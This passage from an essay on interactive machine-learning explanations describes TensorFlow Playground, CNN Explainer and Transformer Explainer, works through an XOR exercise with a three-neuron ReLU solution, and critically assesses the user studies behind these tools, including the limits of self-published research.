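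A laboratory that publishes on its own site chooses its own reviewers, and no outside editor can reject its articles. Distill's editors argued that informal review by colleagues is often faster and more useful than a journal's, and it may be. But outside reviewers ask awkward questions, and one of them prompted Geirhos and colleagues to test whether unfamiliar images explained their result, which made the paper stronger. Articles about Claude are especially hard for outsiders to check because other researchers can't run the same analysis on a closed model. An interactive page lets them explore only the data that Anthropic chose to publish. Distill wasn't fully independent either, since many of its authors and editors knew each other and it often had to bring in acting editors.

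### Three networks in a browser

Teaching tools use the same technology for a different audience, people who want to learn how neural networks work in the first place.

TensorFlow Playground trains a very small network while the user watches. Smilkov, Carter and colleagues explain in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017) that it runs on a small JavaScript library they wrote for it, not on TensorFlow. The network receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and learns to separate blue points from orange ones. Each neuron appears as a box with a heat map of its output for every possible input. Users can change the data, the number of neurons, the learning rate and other settings. The page's address records their choices, so a teacher can send students a link to a particular setup. According to *GAN Lab* (2018), Google used the tool in an internal machine-learning course that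 it later opened to the public.

*CNN Explainer* (2020) presents a tool that runs an image classifier its developers had already trained. The network, Tiny VGG, sorts images into ten classes, including "koala" and "espresso", and classified 70.8 percent of its validation images correctly. The browser computes every layer's activations for an image the user picks or uploads. Clicking a neuron shows the small window of weights sliding across its input, and a further click shows the multiplication at each position with the actual numbers.

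Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 Small. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, designed it around a diagram in which the tokens flow through the model from left to right. The user types a text and sees the attention scores and the probabilities of the next token. A slider sets the temperature $T$, which divides each token's score $z_i$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

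For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 0.67 at a temperature of $T = 1$, 0.87 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.51 at $T = 2$. The slider shows that temperature only makes the probabilities more or less equal, though people often describe it as a creativity setting.

### One exercise in Playground

Google uses Playground for an exercise on a dataset called XOR. A point is blue if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and orange otherwise, so each colour fills two opposite corners of a square. A learner can work through it like this:

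1. Select the XOR data and use only $x_1$ and $x_2$ as inputs.
2. Set the activation to linear, so that each neuron passes on its sum unchanged, and press play. The boundary between the colours stays a straight line however many neurons there are, and no straight line separates these points.
3. Switch to ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, and use one hidden layer of two neurons. The loss is still high.
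4. Add a third neuron. The network can now fit the data.
5. Reset the network and train it again several times. Some runs with three neurons still fail, because the starting weights are random.

Two neurons can get close by computing $|x_1 + x_2| - 0.5$, which is positive in both blue corners and negative in a diagonal strip between them. But this wrongly labels the point (0.1, 0.1) orange and the point (0.9, −0.1) blue.

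With three neurons and inputs between −1 and 1, one exact solution is

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 1) + 2.$$

| Point | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | blue |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | blue |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | orange |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | orange |

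In Playground, the first neuron's box would be blue above one diagonal of the square and blank below it. Training will usually produce different weights, so a trained network's boxes may look very different.

The repeated runs in step 5 teach learners that a failed run may mean the network is too small or that it had an unlucky start, and that one run isn't enough to tell which. A printed diagram of a finished network can't easily show this. But a learner could also finish the exercise by adding neurons until the loss drops, without understanding what any of them compute. In a newer exercise, Google asks learners to get the loss below 0.2 on both training and test data, which they could also do by trial and error.

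### Enjoyment, confidence and quiz scores

The developers of all three tools describe how people responded to them, but they used very different methods.

| Tool | Design | People | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Playground | Informal observation | Not counted | Reactions |
| CNN Explainer | Observed sessions without a comparison group | 16 students | Ratings and comments |
| Transformer Explainer, early version | Each person tried the tool and a blog post | 145 | Preferences and ratings |
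| Transformer Explainer, final version | Random assignment to the tool, a blog post or a video | 90 | A quiz, plus ratings |

Smilkov and colleagues saw onlookers laugh and gasp as a network in Playground failed to separate two spirals, and Reddit users competed to solve the same problem. These reactions show that people enjoyed Playground, but the paper describes no test of whether they learned from it.

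In the CNN Explainer sessions, average ratings were above 6 out of 7 on every question except whether the tool was easy to understand. The students liked it, especially the animations, though one said that convolution was hard to understand from animation alone. Another student uploaded a pizza topped with bell peppers, which the network labelled "bell pepper" with a probability of 0.71 and "ladybug" with 0.2. He guessed that a red dot had caused the second label, a sensible hypothesis that he could have tested by editing out the dot. The paper says that measuring the effect on learning would need a controlled experiment.

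Cho and colleagues ran an experiment with people recruited online who wanted to know how text-generating AI works and rated their own familiarity with it as low. Participants could study for up to 45 minutes with Transformer Explainer, Jay Alammar's illustrated guide to GPT-2, or a video series by 3Blue1Brown. The researchers cut irrelevant material from the guide and the videos. Everyone then took the same closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions.

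People who used the tool answered 73.3 percent of the questions correctly, about five out of seven, which was significantly better than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for both comparisons). These p-values come from one-sided tests, which only test whether the tool's users did better. Two-sided tests would give about 0.04, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

Video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored as low on the quiz as the blog readers. One viewer said they couldn't remember the details when the quiz came. Self-ratings alone would have shown no clear difference between the tool and the video. The questionnaires for ConceptViz and CNN Explainer measured the same kind of self-reported impression, so high ratings on them are weak evidence of understanding.

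The experiment also has weaknesses. Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the 128 people who started, for reasons such as failing simple questions about the material or using it for less than five minutes. Some exclusions are reasonable, but these happened after random assignment and could bias the comparison if one group lost more of its weaker learners than another. Three instructors chose the learning objectives and helped review the questions, and two of them co-wrote the paper. The quiz avoided mathematical detail and came straight after the session, so it could not measure what participants remembered later.

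It is also unclear which part of the tool helped. Cho and colleagues credit the interactivity, and 26 of the 30 people who used the tool named it among the most helpful features. Scores were also comparatively low for the MLP layers, the topic with no interactive elements of its own. But users rated the guided learning card, which explains the model in 20 short steps of text, most useful. The developers had added it after testers of the earlier version didn't know where to start. Comparing the tool with a version that has the same card but a static diagram would show how much the interaction adds.

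There is even less evidence on whether interactive articles improve understanding. Education research supports some of the techniques they use, such as quizzing readers or asking them to explain ideas to themselves. But interactive features can help only the readers who use them, and The New York Times has said that only a fraction of its readers interact with its graphics. Distill's editorials report numbers of readers, citations and opened notebooks, but no tests of what readers understood.

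The Transformer Explainer result doesn't fill this gap because it concerns beginners learning settled material, whereas Distill and Anthropic mostly present new claims to researchers. A useful experiment would give researchers the same article with either interactive or static figures, then ask them which of its claims the evidence supports. Interactive figures let readers look for counterexamples, but they could also make a weak claim more convincing, much as the videos left people more confident than their quiz scores justified.
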